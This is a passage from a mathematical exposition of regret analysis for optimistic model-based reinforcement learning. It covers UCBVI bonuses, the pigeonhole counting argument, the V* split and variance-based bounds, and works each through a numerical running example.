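The first inequality replaces V^k_{h+1} with the smaller V*_{h+1}. This can only lower the average, since the probabilities in P̂ are never negative. The second inequality is the bound from the good event. Every action's optimistic value is therefore at least its true value, so the highest optimistic value, V_h^k(s), is at least V*_h(s).

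The proof in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* applies the concentration bound only to V*. Because V* is fixed, the bonus needs no factor of S.

A Bernstein bonus is smaller, but it complicates the induction. The agent does not know V*, so it has to use the variance of V^k, which can be lower than the variance of V* even when V^k is higher than V*. For example, if V* is 0 in one next state and 20 in another, while V^k is 20 in both, the variance of V^k is zero, and so is the variance part of the bonus.

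Azar and colleagues add a further bonus to make up for such differences. Chen and colleagues prove that a large enough 1/n term in the bonus is sufficient. If the planned value of one next state s' rises by a small amount x, the average P̂V rises by P̂(s')·x. They show that the variance part of the bonus falls by at most that much when it is larger than the 1/n part. When it is smaller, the 1/n part sets the bonus, which does not change. The planned total therefore never falls when V rises, so the induction holds.

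### Regret depends only on the policy played

On the good event, optimism removes the unknown policy π* from the loss in episode k:

V*_1(s_1^k) − V_1^{π^k}(s_1^k) ≤ V_1^k(s_1^k) − V_1^{π^k}(s_1^k).

Both terms on the right belong to the policy that the agent plays: V_1^k is the value that the agent predicts for π^k, and V_1^{π^k} is the policy's true value. This step uses optimism only at the start of the episode, as Foster and Rakhlin point out, but the induction needs it at the later steps to get there. The simulation lemma, with the bonuses as extra rewards, then gives

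V_1^k(s_1^k) − V_1^{π^k}(s_1^k) ≤ Σ_{h=1}^{H} E[ b_h^k(s_h,a_h) + (P̂_h^k − P_h)V^k_{h+1}(s_h,a_h) ],

where the expectation is over the path of π^k in the real environment. The relation is an inequality because clipping can only lower the planned value.

A pair that π^k does not reach has weight zero in this sum, however wrong the model is there. The planner did not underestimate that pair's value and still chose another path, so avoiding it adds no regret beyond the errors on the path the agent took. A pair that π^k does reach has weight equal to the probability of reaching it, and every visit raises its count. The L1 bound covers the second part of each term, since V^k is not fixed in advance. In the running example, a pair with 10,000 visits contributes at most 0.72 + 0.80 = 1.52 times its weight. An episode can therefore have large regret only if it is likely to pass through pairs about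 which the agent has little data.

The inequality can overstate the regret. Once the agent plays the optimal policy, its true regret per episode is zero, but V_1^k stays above V*_1 until the bonuses become negligible, and the bound includes that difference.

Suppose the agent in the machine example knows steps 2 and 3 exactly, starts each of a million episodes with a working machine, and has seen seven breakdowns in ten runs at step 1. Without bonuses it always chooses servicing, as before, and loses 100,000 in total. The bound above does not apply to this agent, because its planned value of 2.2 is below the optimal 2.3.

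With two actions and up to a million visits to each, ln(2/δ') is 19.8 and the bonus is about 9.4/√n. After ten runs, running has a value of 2.18 under P̂ and a bonus of 2.99, and the planner clips their sum to 3. After 1,000 services, the optimistic value of servicing is 2.2 + 0.3 = 2.5, so the agent runs the machine and learns more about breakdowns. On the good event, the optimistic value of running never falls below 2.3. The agent therefore services only while the bonus for servicing is at least 0.1, which is at most about 8,900 times, and loses at most about 890.

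The bonuses also direct exploration over several steps. Foster and Rakhlin describe a "combination lock", a chain of states in which one of two actions leads to the next state and the other to a dead end. The only reward is at the end of the chain, which random actions almost never reach. An optimistic planner gives an untried action at the far end of the explored part of the chain the value H, and the backward recursion passes that value along the known transitions to the starting state. The agent therefore goes to the least explored part of the chain, and its regret is polynomial in S, A and H.

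### Plausible models or bonuses

The agent can also be optimistic without bonuses by keeping the set of all models that are consistent with its data, for instance every P̃ whose L1 distance from P̂ is within Weissman's bound at each state, action and step. It then chooses the policy and the model from this set that together give the highest value. On the good event, the set contains the true P, so this value is at least V*, and the proof needs no induction. UCRL2, an algorithm for tasks without resets, uses this method.

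Neu and Pike-Burke (2020), in *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, call such methods model-optimistic and methods like UCBVI value-optimistic. In their account, model-optimistic methods are easier to analyse but harder to compute, because they search over policies and models jointly. They prove that every model-optimistic method of a broad class is also a value-optimistic one. Its bonus is the most that a plausible model can add to the average next value:

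b_h^k(s,a) = max over plausible P̃ of Σ_s' ( P̃(s'|s,a) − P̂_h^k(s'|s,a) ) · V^k_{h+1}(s').

The backward recursion with this bonus finds the same optimistic value as the joint search.

The joint search is hard because it involves the product of two unknowns, the probability of reaching a state-action pair and the transition probabilities from there. Neu and Pike-Burke replace the product with a single unknown, the probability of passing through s, a and s' in turn. The problem then becomes convex, and Lagrangian duality, which turns a constrained maximization into an equivalent minimization, gives the recursion. The result holds if the measure of distance between P̃ and P̂ is convex and if multiplying both arguments by a positive constant multiplies the distance by the same constant. Every norm meets these conditions, as does the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

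For an L1 set of radius ε, the best plausible model moves up to ε/2 of probability from the worst next states to the best one, so the bonus is at most ε/2 times the spread of V^k. In the machine example, if the agent has run the machine 1,000 times and the estimated breakdown probability is 0.5, the radius is 0.2, the spread of the next values is 0.6, and the optimistic value of running is 2.36. The Hoeffding bonus uses H = 3 in place of the actual spread and gives a value of 2.60. After ten runs, the L1 set allows almost any model, but the value of running is at most 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 under any model, while the bonus planner's value reaches its cap of 3. Neu and Pike-Burke show that clipping is unnecessary when the bonuses are derived exactly from a set of models.

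The shape of the set determines the bonus and the regret. The last column of this table ignores constants and logarithms.

| Distance that defines the set | Order of the bonus after n visits | Regret over T steps | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 distance | √(S/n) times the spread of V | S√(H³AT) | 8.0 million |
| Separate limit on each next state's probability | Σ_s' √(P̂(s')/n) · \|V(s') − P̂V\| | H√(SΓAT) | 1.8 million |
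| Kullback–Leibler or χ² divergence | √(S · Var_P̂(V)/n) | HS√(AT) | 1.8 million |

Γ is the largest number of next states that any action can lead to, here ten. The optimal rate, H√(SAT), is about 566,000 in this example, and even the better sets give a bound √10 times larger. A set that contains all of P must allow for errors in every direction, including those that do not affect V*, while UCBVI's bonus only has to cover the error in the average of V* over next states.

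One can also describe a variant of UCBVI by a set of models that limits only how much P̃ changes the average of the planned values. Neu and Pike-Burke note, however, that the dependence between P̂ and the planned values again complicates proving that P lies in this set.

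## Summing errors over episodes by counting visits

For a single episode, the simulation lemma and optimism bound the loss by the bonuses and model errors on the policy's path, averaged over the paths it might take. But the agent takes only one of these paths, and only visits on that path raise its counts. To bound the total regret, we have to relate the errors to the visits that reduce them. The rest of the argument is mostly arithmetic, since K episodes contain exactly HK visits, spread over only SAH triples of state, action and step.

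### Following the path the agent took

Write s_h and a_h for the state and action at step h of episode k, and let g_h be the gap between the planned value and the true value of the policy at that state:

g_h = V_h^k(s_h) − V_h^{π^k}(s_h).

On the good event every gap lies between 0 and H. Subtracting the Bellman equation of π^k from the planner's recursion gives, as in the proof of the simulation lemma,

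g_h ≤ b_h^k(s_h,a_h) + (P̂_h^k − P_h)V^k_{h+1}(s_h,a_h) + P_h(V^k_{h+1} − V^{π^k}_{h+1})(s_h,a_h).

The last term is the expected gap at the next state. The simulation lemma keeps this expectation and expands it further. Here we replace it with g_{h+1}, the gap at the state the agent did reach, and write the difference as ξ_h:

ξ_h = P_h(V^k_{h+1} − V^{π^k}_{h+1})(s_h,a_h) − g_{h+1}.

Repeating this at every step and adding up the episodes gives a bound on the regret that involves only the observed path:

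Regret(K) ≤ Σ_{k=1}^{K} Σ_{h=1}^{H} [ b_h^k(s_h^k,a_h^k) + (P̂_h^k − P_h)V^k_{h+1}(s_h^k,a_h^k) + ξ_h^k ].

The three parts are the bonuses, the model error and the sampling noise.

In the two-state example, the true staying probability is 0.95 and the learned one is 0.97. At step 2 the gap is 2.19 if the agent is still in the good state and 0 if it has fallen into the bad one, so the expected gap is 2.08. The noise is 2.08 − 2.19 = −0.11 if the agent stays and 2.08 − 0 = 2.08 if it falls. Staying is nineteen times as likely as falling, so the noise averages zero.

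The running sum of the noise is a martingale with HK terms, none larger than H, so Azuma's inequality bounds it by order H√(HK). The bound is 291,000 in the running example with δ = 0.01, and it does not depend on S or A. Azar and colleagues obtain the same order, which they write as H√T, and expect that Freedman's inequality would lower it to √(HT).

Chen and colleagues unroll only the planned value and compare the result with the rewards the agent collects. Their noise therefore consists of the difference between the planned value of the next state and its average, and the difference between the episode's total reward and the policy's value. The second difference is at most H per episode and adds up to order H√K, or about 65,000 in the running example.

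### What one visit costs

The model error involves V^k, so its bound has to hold for every V at once, as the L1 bound does. After N earlier visits to the triple,

|(P̂_h^k − P_h)V^k_{h+1}| ≤ (H/2)·‖P̂_h^k − P_h‖₁ ≤ H·√( S·ln(2/δ') / (2N) ).

A visit therefore contributes model error of order H√(S/N) and a bonus of order H√(1/N). In the running example, with the previous section's confidence levels, the bonus is about 72/√N and the model error is at most 80/√N, for a total of at most about 152/√N. The two terms are close because the logarithm is large and there are only ten states. As S grows, the model error dominates.

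No gap exceeds H, so we can also cap each visit's contribution at H. In the running example, the cap of 20 applies until the triple has 58 earlier visits. The cap also covers the first visit, when the agent has no estimate. We can count that visit as if N were 1, because this gives 152, which is more than 20.

### The pigeonhole argument

Suppose the agent visits one triple N times over the whole run. Just before these visits the count is 0, 1, 2, …, N − 1, whatever the episodes in which they occur. The sum of 1/√count over the visits, with the first visit counted as 1, is therefore

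1 + 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√(N−1).

Since √n − √(n−1) = 1/(√n + √(n−1)) ≥ 1/(2√n), each term 1/√n in the sum is at most 2(√n − √(n−1)). These bounds add up to 2√m from n = 1 to m. At n = 1 the bound is 2 and the term is 1, and the extra 1 covers the first visit, when the count is still 0. The whole sum is therefore at most 2√N.

The counts of different triples are unknown in advance, but their total is not. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of √N over a number of triples is at most the square root of that number times the total count. There are SAH triples with HK visits between them, so

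Σ_k Σ_h 1/√N_h^k(s_h^k,a_h^k) ≤ Σ_triples 2√N ≤ 2·√(SAH·HK) = 2H√(SAK),

with first visits counted as 1. The name "pigeonhole" refers to the fact that HK visits cannot all go to rarely visited triples, because each visit makes its triple less rare.

In the machine example from the first section, an agent might, at step 1 of 27 episodes, run a working machine 16 times, service a working machine 9 times and service a broken one twice. For the triple with 9 visits, the sum is 1 + 1 + 0.71 + 0.58 + 0.50 + 0.45 + 0.41 + 0.38 + 0.35 = 5.37.

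| Triple at step 1 | Visits N | Sum of 1/√count | Limit 2√N | Sum of 1/count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| working, run | 16 | 7.41 | 8 | 4.32 |
| working, service | 9 | 5.37 | 6 | 3.72 |
| broken, service | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 2 |
| Total | 27 | 14.79 | 16.83 | 10.04 |

For three triples and 27 total visits, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is 2·√(3·27) = 18. Nine visits to each triple would give a sum of 16.1, and 27 visits to a single triple would give 9.8. The sum is largest when visits are spread evenly, so the proof can use this worst case regardless of how the agent divided its visits.

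Later proofs also need the last column. For one triple the sum of 1/count is 1 + 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N−1), which is at most 2 + ln N. Chen and colleagues state the total over all triples as

Σ_k Σ_h 1/max{N_h^k(s_h^k,a_h^k), 1} ≤ 2SAH·log₂K.

The sum of 1/N over all visits, where N is the visit count, grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes K. In the running example it is at most about 12,600, while the sum of 1/√N can be as large as 253,000. Four times as many episodes would add only about 1,100 to the first bound but would double the second. Error terms that shrink like 1/N, such as the second term of Bernstein's inequality, therefore contribute a total that grows only logarithmically in K. The sum of 1/N also appears when the error at each visit is c/√N and c varies between visits, because Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the sum of these errors by √(Σc²) · √(Σ1/N).

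Under stage-dependent dynamics, the agent visits a triple at most once per episode, so the count before the episode is also the count before the visit. Under stationary dynamics, it may visit the same pair several times in one episode, while its estimate still uses the count from before the episode. Azar and colleagues treat pairs with fewer than H earlier visits separately. For the other pairs, an episode can at most double the count, so using the old count inflates 1/√N by a factor of at most √2. Each episode that includes a pair with fewer than H visits raises that pair's count, so there are at most SAH such episodes. Each adds at most H to the regret, so together they add at most SAH², which is 16,000 in the running example.

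### The first complete bound

Multiplying the cost of a visit, H√S up to logarithms, by the sum of 1/√N gives H√S·H√(SAK). The bonuses add order H²√(SAK) and the noise order H√(HK). Leaving out logarithms, the regret is therefore

Õ( H²S√(AK) ), with probability of order 1 − δ.

The noise is smaller than this leading term by a factor of S√(HA). In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, Foster and Rakhlin prove a rate of HS√(AT) over T episodes when the rewards total at most 1 per episode. Rescaling the rewards to total at most H multiplies this by H, which gives the same rate as the leading term above.

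In the running example, the bound H²S√(AK) is 400 · 10 · √4,000,000 = 8 million, or an average of 8 per episode, against the trivial limit of 20 million, or 20 per episode. Since the bound grows like √K and the trivial limit like K, the two cross at K = H²S²A, or 160,000 episodes. The bound on average loss falls to 0.1 after 6.4 billion episodes, 200 times as many as the optimal rate would require.

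These numbers leave out constants and logarithms. With those included, each visit adds 152/√N, and the sum is 152 · 253,000, or about 38 million. The proven bound is then worse than the trivial one at a million episodes and becomes better only after about 3.7 million.

If the dynamics are stationary, the HK visits fall on SA pairs instead of SAH triples, and the rate drops by a factor of √H to H^{3/2}·S√(AK), or about 1.8 million in the example. Azar and colleagues write this rate as HS√(AT) and credit it to UCRL2, the algorithm for which this counting argument was developed.

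Deriving the time-dependent bound by replacing S with HS in the stationary bound gives H^{5/2}·S√(AK), which is √H worse than the direct proof. *Unifying PAC and Regret* converts UCRL2's bound to this form. The factor S in the bound is a product of two square roots, one from the number of state-action pairs and one from the number of possible next states. Time-stamping the states multiplies the number of pairs by H, but from step h the agent can still reach only the S states of step h + 1. The substitution multiplies both numbers by H, which adds the extra √H.

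### Visits that happened and visits that were expected

The simulation lemma weights each error by w_h^k(s,a), the probability that π^k reaches the pair (s,a) at step h, while the pigeonhole argument counts actual visits. These counts match the probabilities on average but can differ substantially from them in a single run.

Suppose every policy reaches a certain triple with probability 0.01 in each episode. Until the first visit, that triple adds 0.01 · 20 = 0.2 to the lemma's sum per episode. The first visit takes 100 episodes on average, so the triple adds 20 on average by then, the same amount that one first visit adds on the observed path. But in about 0.7% of runs, the first visit takes more than 500 episodes, and the triple adds more than 100 before its count increases.

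The proof above uses the noise terms ξ to handle the discrepancy, converting expected gaps into observed ones step by step. Foster and Rakhlin instead first take the simulation lemma's expectation over whole paths, and only then use Azuma's inequality to replace the expected errors with those on the path taken.

Other proofs keep the expected visits and show that the actual counts cannot lag far behind them. UBEV, the optimistic algorithm of *Unifying PAC and Regret*, has such a proof. Its good event includes the statement that, for every triple and every episode,

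N_h^k(s,a) ≥ ½·Σ_{i<k} w_h^i(s,a) − ln(9SAH/δ).

Once the expected number of visits reaches four times the logarithm, the actual count is at least a quarter of the expected number. In the running example with δ = 0.01, the logarithm is 13.5, so the threshold is 54 expected visits. The triple with probability 0.01 reaches it after 5,400 episodes.

Triples that the policy almost never reaches might not collect enough visits in any reasonable time. To show that an episode's gap is at most ε, the proof therefore ignores triples with w below ε/(3H²S). A fixed policy can reach at most S pairs at each of H steps, and an error at any of them loses at most H in reward, so the ignored triples contribute at most ε/3 to the gap. In the running example with ε = 1, the cutoff is one in 12,000.

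The remaining episodes are those in which the policy has at least the cutoff probability of reaching a triple with too few expected visits so far. Each one adds at least the cutoff to that triple's expected visits, which can happen only a limited number of times before the triple has enough. This second pigeonhole argument gives at most order S²AH³/ε such episodes, up to logarithmic factors. In all other episodes the expected errors shrink as they did on the observed path, and at most order S²AH⁴/ε² of them have a gap above ε.

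The paper calls this kind of guarantee Uniform-PAC, after "probably approximately correct". It means that, with high probability, the limit on the number of episodes with a gap above ε holds for every ε at once. Uniform-PAC also implies a regret bound. If at most C/ε² episodes have a gap above ε, for every ε, then the j-th largest gap is at most √(C/j), and the gaps of K episodes add up to at most 2√(CK), by the same sum of 1/√n as before. With C = S²AH⁴, this is again of order H²S√(AK). The two methods also agree in the running example, where S²AH⁴/ε² equals a million episodes at ε = 8, the average loss found above.

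A limit on the number of episodes that lose more than one fixed ε still allows the agent to lose almost ε in every remaining episode. The paper shows that such a limit guarantees regret of order K^(2/3) at best, even with the best choice of ε. The trajectory proof bounds only the total regret, so it allows a few very bad episodes late in the run as long as the sum stays within the bound.

Zanette and Brunskill (2019), in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge*, also weight errors by expected visits. Their algorithm, EULER, keeps a lower estimate of the optimal value as well as the optimistic one. At any state, the difference between the two is at most on the order of an expected sum over the rest of the episode, whose terms shrink like 1/√N in the visit count N and never exceed H. Visit counts therefore bound the error in the agent's value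 estimates as well as its regret, and EULER uses this difference in its bonuses.

### Which factors are avoidable

The bound of 8 million is about 14 times the optimal rate of 566,000. The ratio is exactly √(SH), with a factor of √10 from the number of states and √20 from the horizon. The bound's dependence on A and K matches the lower bound.

One √S comes from the number of triples the agent has to learn about, and no algorithm can avoid it. The other comes from the L1 bound on the model error, which has to hold for every V, even though V^k should approach the fixed V* with enough visits. Azar and colleagues point out that a state-action pair has S next-state probabilities but only one value. If the model error added no more to the regret per visit than the bonus does, the rate would be H²√(SAK), or 2.5 million in the example.

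One factor of H in the H² comes from spreading HK visits over SAH triples, since √(SAH·HK) = H√(SAK). The other is the range of V, which the proof counts in full at every visit. The next state's value can swing between 0 and H at one step of an episode, but it can hardly do so at every step. If H = 20, for example, an agent whose value drops from 20 to 0 at step 1 cannot lose any more at step 2. The lower bound has H^{3/2} where this proof has H², so the bound can improve by at most a factor of √H.

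## Estimating values instead of whole distributions

The L1 bound covers the errors in all S next-state probabilities of a state-action pair, but the planner uses those probabilities only to compute one number, the average P̂V^k. That average can be estimated well even when the distribution is estimated poorly. In the earlier example with 1,000 equally likely next states and 100 visits, the error in the average was about 18 for a V chosen to match the errors in P̂ and about 1.0 for a V fixed in advance.

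The bonus already takes advantage of this and has no factor of S. The √S comes from a second confidence width, which the regret proof uses to bound (P̂ − P)V^k and the agent never computes. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, this width is 4√S times the bonus. A tighter bound on (P̂ − P)V^k therefore removes the √S without changing the algorithm.

### The bias in (P̂ − P)V^k

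Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to this error, because V^k and P̂ come from the same episodes. Under stage-dependent dynamics, V^k and P̂ use transitions from different steps, and Chen and colleagues point out that only the visit counts link them.

Suppose an action leads to state x or state y with probability 1/2 each, and the agent has taken it twice. Both states have true value 10, but the planned value V^k of each is 20 before the first visit and 10 + 5/√n after n visits. If the agent reached each state once, P̂ is exact and the error P̂V^k − PV^k is zero. If it reached x twice, the planned value is 13.54 for x and 20 for y, so P̂V^k is 13.54, PV^k is 16.77, and the error is −3.23. Reaching y twice gives the same error. The average error is therefore −1.62, whereas it would be zero for a fixed V.

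Under stationary dynamics, the same transitions can enter both P̂ and V^k, and the bias can be positive. For example, an agent might be in a state that pays a reward of 1 per step, where it remains with probability 1/2 after each step and otherwise moves permanently to a state that pays nothing. With two steps left, the rewarding state is worth 1.5, and the learned model estimates its value as 1 + p̂, where p̂ is the observed frequency of remaining. The error one step earlier is (p̂ − 1/2)(1 + p̂). If the agent remained in three of four tries, the estimated probability and value are both too high, and the error is +0.44. If it remained in one of four, the error is only −0.31. The average error over all outcomes of four tries is 1/16, which equals the variance of p̂.

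After n tries this bias is 1/(4n), which shrinks much faster than the random error of order 1/√n. A regret proof needs a similar statement for every problem and every V^k that the planner might compute.

The proof of optimism avoided this difficulty by replacing V^k with the smaller V*, which works for a lower bound on the planned value. The regret proof requires an upper bound, and the same replacement then leaves a remainder that must also be bounded.

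### Splitting off the optimal value

Azar and colleagues solve the problem by adding and subtracting V*:

(P̂ − P)V^k = (P̂ − P)V* + (P̂ − P)(V^k − V*).

V* is fixed, so on the good event the first term is at most the bonus b, as in the proof of optimism. It therefore adds order H√(1/N) to the regret bound per visit and at most doubles the contribution of the bonuses. Under stationary dynamics the agent pools its visits from all steps, but V* still changes from step to step, so the proof needs one inequality per step. This only increases the logarithmic factor.

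The other term, (P̂ − P)(V^k − V*), is the correction. It multiplies an error in the model by an error in the planned values, and both shrink as data accumulate. Bounding it by H times the L1 distance would bring back the √S, so the proof instead uses V^k ≥ V* ≥ V^{π^k}, which holds on the good event. The difference V^k − V* therefore lies between 0 and V^k − V^{π^k}, the gap that already appears in the regret recursion.

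### Likely and unlikely next states

Bernstein's inequality, applied to each next state separately, gives

|P̂(s') − P(s')| ≤ √( 2·P(s')·L / N ) + 2L/(3N),

where L is the logarithm from the union bound. The error for a rare next state is much smaller than for a common one. With S times as many inequalities in the good event, L rises from 25.8 to 28.1 in the running example. The same pair of Bernstein bounds, one for each next state and one for V*, appears under stage-dependent dynamics in the good event of *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (2025).

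To bound the correction, multiply each error by V^k(s') − V*(s') and add over the next states. The square-root terms need two cases.

Call s' likely if N·P(s') ≥ 2H²L, which means that the expected number of arrivals in s' over the N visits is at least 2H²L. Then

√(2·P(s')·L/N) = P(s')·√( 2L / (N·P(s')) ) ≤ P(s')/H.

Together the likely next states contribute at most 1/H times the average gap at the next step.

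If s' is unlikely, N·P(s') is below 2H²L, and

√(2·P(s')·L/N) = √( 2L·N·P(s') ) / N ≤ 2HL/N.

The gap at s' is at most H, so an unlikely state contributes at most 2H²L/N, and S of them contribute at most 2SH²L/N. The 2L/(3N) terms add at most 2SHL/(3N). The sum is at most (8/3)·SH²L/N, which is how *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) states the bound.

In the running example, the threshold 2H²L is about 22,500 arrivals. The table shows a state-action pair with 100,000 visits and three possible next states, one of which is rare and still poorly understood.

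| Next state | Probability | Expected arrivals | V^k − V* | Square-root term times V^k − V* | Limit used in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (likely) | 0.5 | 50,000 | 1 | 0.017 | 0.025 |
| y (likely) | 0.499 | 49,900 | 1 | 0.017 | 0.025 |
| z (unlikely) | 0.001 | 100 | 20 | 0.015 | 0.225 |

The 2L/(3N) terms add another 0.004, so the correction is at most 0.053. The bonus after the same number of visits is 0.23. The bound on z is fifteen times too large because the proof treats every unlikely state as if its expected arrivals were just below the threshold.

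### The factor 1 + 1/H

For g_h, the gap at the state the agent reaches at step h, the bounds above give

g_h ≤ (1 + 1/H) · (average gap at the next state) + 2b_h + (8/3)·SH²L/N.

The likely next states in the correction raise the weight on the average gap at the next state from 1 to 1 + 1/H. As before, the proof replaces the average gap with g_{h+1} plus noise and repeats the step until the end of the episode.

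Each step multiplies all later terms by 1 + 1/H, so no term has a weight above (1 + 1/H)^H. This bound is 2.65 for H = 20 and stays below e ≈ 2.72 for every H. This is why the threshold for a likely state contains H². If each step instead added a fixed 10%, the factor would be 6.7 over 20 steps and about 13,800 over 100 steps.

The factor e depends partly on the choice of threshold. Raising the threshold by a factor of 100 lowers the extra weight to 1/(10H) per step and the total factor to at most 1.11, but it makes the bound on the unlikely states ten times larger.

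The weights are fixed numbers, so the weighted noise terms still average zero, and Azuma's inequality bounds their sum by order H√(HK), as before. Azar and colleagues separately convert the likely states' contribution into a term along the observed path, which adds a second noise sum of order only √T.

By the pigeonhole argument, the terms 2b_h add up to order H²√(SAK), and the remainders SH²/N add up to order H³S²A times a factor logarithmic in K. The remainders still contain the factor S, but their sum grows much more slowly with K than the sum of the terms 2b_h.

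Chen and colleagues reach the same result without separating likely from unlikely states. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the correction at one visit is at most of order √(S/N) times the root of the average squared gap at the next state. Summed over all visits, this is at most the square root of the product of S, the sum of 1/N, and the sum of the average squared gaps. The sum of 1/N is of order SAH. Let X bound the total gap over all episodes at any one step. Since a squared gap is at most H times the gap and there are H steps, the squared gaps add up to at most H²X, apart from noise. The corrections therefore total at most order √(H³S²A·X).

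The unknown X now appears on both sides. If B stands for the bonuses, the V* terms and the noise, then, leaving out logarithms and constants,

X ≤ B + √(H³S²A·X) ≤ B + X/2 + H³S²A/2,

because the root of a product is at most half the sum of its factors. Moving X/2 to the left gives X ≤ 2B + H³S²A. The remainder is the same as before, and a factor of 2 takes the place of e.

According to *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023), most earlier analyses of model-based algorithms, including Zanette and Brunskill's, rely on the V* split. The weak point of this split is the correction term, because V^k can stay far from V* while the visit counts are small.

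### The theorem and its conditions

For stationary dynamics and the bonus 7HL/√N, Azar and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Regret(K) ≤ 20·HL·√(SAT) + 250·H²S²A·L², with L = ln(5HSAT/δ).

The leading term of the regret bound is of order H√(SAT), compared with HS√(AT) for UCRL2. When the dynamics depend on the stage, the leading term becomes H²√(SAK) and the lower-order term becomes H³S²A, which is smaller than replacing S with HS would give.

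| Dynamics | Rate with the L1 bound | Rate with the V* split | Optimal rate | Remainder with the V* split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | HS√(AT): 1.8 million | H√(SAT): 566,000 | √(HSAT): 126,000 | H²S²A: 160,000 |
| Stage-dependent | H²S√(AK): 8.0 million | H²√(SAK): 2.5 million | √(H³SAK): 566,000 | H³S²A: 3.2 million |

The figures are for the running example and omit constants and logarithms. The number 566,000 appears twice because H√(SAT) is both the rate Hoeffding bonuses achieve under stationary dynamics and the best possible rate under stage-dependent dynamics.

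Drago and colleagues rechecked the proof to tighten its constants and found two errors in the original statement. One concerns the sample size from which the leading term dominates. Azar and colleagues give the condition T ≥ HS³A, which is 80,000 steps, or 4,000 episodes, in the stationary running example. At that point the remainder is 160,000, still larger than the leading term of about 36,000. The correct condition, which already appears in the original paper's appendix, is T at least of order H²S³A, or 1.6 million steps (80,000 episodes). Under stage-dependent dynamics the corresponding condition is K at least of order H²S³A, or 1.6 million episodes, so the remainder in the table is still larger than the leading term at a million episodes.

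The other error is a missing factor of e, which the recursion produces and the original theorem leaves out. The version by Drago and colleagues includes it:

Regret(K) ≤ 10e·HL·√(SAT) + (8/3)e·H²S²A·L².

Their bonus is 2HL/√N, three and a half times smaller than the original. In the stationary running example, it falls below H after about 3,500 visits to a pair, compared with 35,000 for the original. Their optimism proof needs only 2H√(L/N), so the bonus is still larger than necessary by a factor of √L, or about 5.

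With all constants included, both theorems give bounds above the trivial limit of 20 million in this example. The gain from the V* split also depends on the number of states. With ten states, the bonus and the model error together add 152/√N per visit under the L1 bound. Under the split, two bonuses add 144/√N, but the recursion factor more than cancels the difference. With 1,000 states and 10,000 visits, the split reduces the total per visit from about 4.6 to 1.6, before the recursion factor and the remainder are included.

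In both rows of the table, the new rate is √20 (about 4.5) times the optimal rate, because the Hoeffding bonus still uses the full range H at every visit.

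## Using variances to shorten the sum over time steps

The law of total variance bounds the sum, over an episode, of the variances of the next state's value. With bonuses based on these variances, this bound removes the remaining factor of √H from the regret.

### The law of total variance for an episode

Fix a policy π and a starting state, and let R be the total reward of one episode. R is random because the next states are. Write Var_h(V^π_{h+1}) for the variance of the next state's value when the next state follows P_h(·|s_h,a_h). The law states that

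E[ Σ_{h=1}^{H} Var_h(V^π_{h+1}) ] = Var(R) ≤ H²/4.

The inequality holds because R lies between 0 and H. Chen and colleagues use the simpler limit H², and their proof takes only a few lines. Define the surprise at step h as

D_h = r_h(s_h,a_h) + V^π_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) − V^π_h(s_h).

By the Bellman equation, D_h is the value of the state the agent reaches minus the average value of the next state. Given the past, its mean is zero and the mean of its square is the one-step variance. When we add up the D_h over all steps, the intermediate values cancel, which leaves R − V^π_1(s_1). If we square this sum and take the expectation, the products D_h·D_j with h < j have mean zero, because D_j has mean zero given everything up to step j. The variance of R is therefore the expected sum of the one-step variances.

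We can check this with the machine from the first section, which breaks with probability 0.5 after each run and then stays broken. An agent that runs it at every step of a three-step episode earns 1.75 on average.

| What happens | Probability | D_1 | D_2 | D_3 | Sum | R − 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks after step 1 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | 1 − 1.75 |
| Breaks after step 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 2 − 1.75 |
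| Still works at step 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 3 − 1.75 |

The mean squares of the three columns are 0.5625, 0.125 and 0, which sum to 0.6875. The variance of R is 0.5·0.5625 + 0.25·0.0625 + 0.25·1.5625, which is also 0.6875.

In the two-state example with H = 20 and a staying probability of 0.95, the one-step variance at step 1 is 7.4. If it stayed at that value for all 20 steps, the sum would be 147. The expected sum is 49, because the variance shrinks as fewer steps remain and is zero once the agent has fallen into the bad state. The sum is 62 if the agent never falls and 7.4 if it falls right after step 1, so the law of total variance holds only on average.

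The one-step variances add up to at most H²/4, or 100 for H = 20, and a single step can account for most of that total. If a fair coin at step 1 decides whether the other 19 steps all give a reward of 1 or all give 0, the variance is about 90 at that step and zero afterwards. Averaged over the steps, the one-step variance is at most H/4 = 5, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.2, while Hoeffding's inequality allows for 10 at every step. Chen and colleagues point out that bounding the variance at each step separately by H² would give H³ for the sum, and the regret bound would then not be optimal.

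### Adding up Bernstein bonuses

The Bernstein bonus that Chen and colleagues analyse is

b_h^k(s,a) = c_1·√( Var_P̂(V^k_{h+1})·L / N ) + c_2·HL / N,

where N is the visit count, L is the logarithm from the union bound, and c_1 and c_2 are constants. Late in learning, V^k is close to the value of the policy the agent plays and P̂ is close to P. A visit then costs about √(Var/N), where Var is the one-step variance in the law. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

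Σ √(Var/N) ≤ √(Σ Var) · √(Σ 1/N),

with all sums over the HK visits. By the law of total variance, the sum of the variances is of order KH². The sum of 1/N is of order SAH up to a logarithm, by the pigeonhole argument. The product of the two roots is √(KH²·SAH) = √(H³SAK).

In the running example, KH² is 400 million and SAH is 800, so the rate is 566,000. If the variance were of order H² at every visit, the first sum would be 8 billion and the rate 2.5 million, as with Hoeffding bonuses. The HL/N part of the bonus adds only a term of order SAH², or 16,000.

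For stationary dynamics, Azar and colleagues prove that their version of the algorithm, with probability at least 1 − δ, has

Regret(K) ≤ 30·HL·√(SAK) + 2500·H²S²A·L² + 4·√(H³KL).

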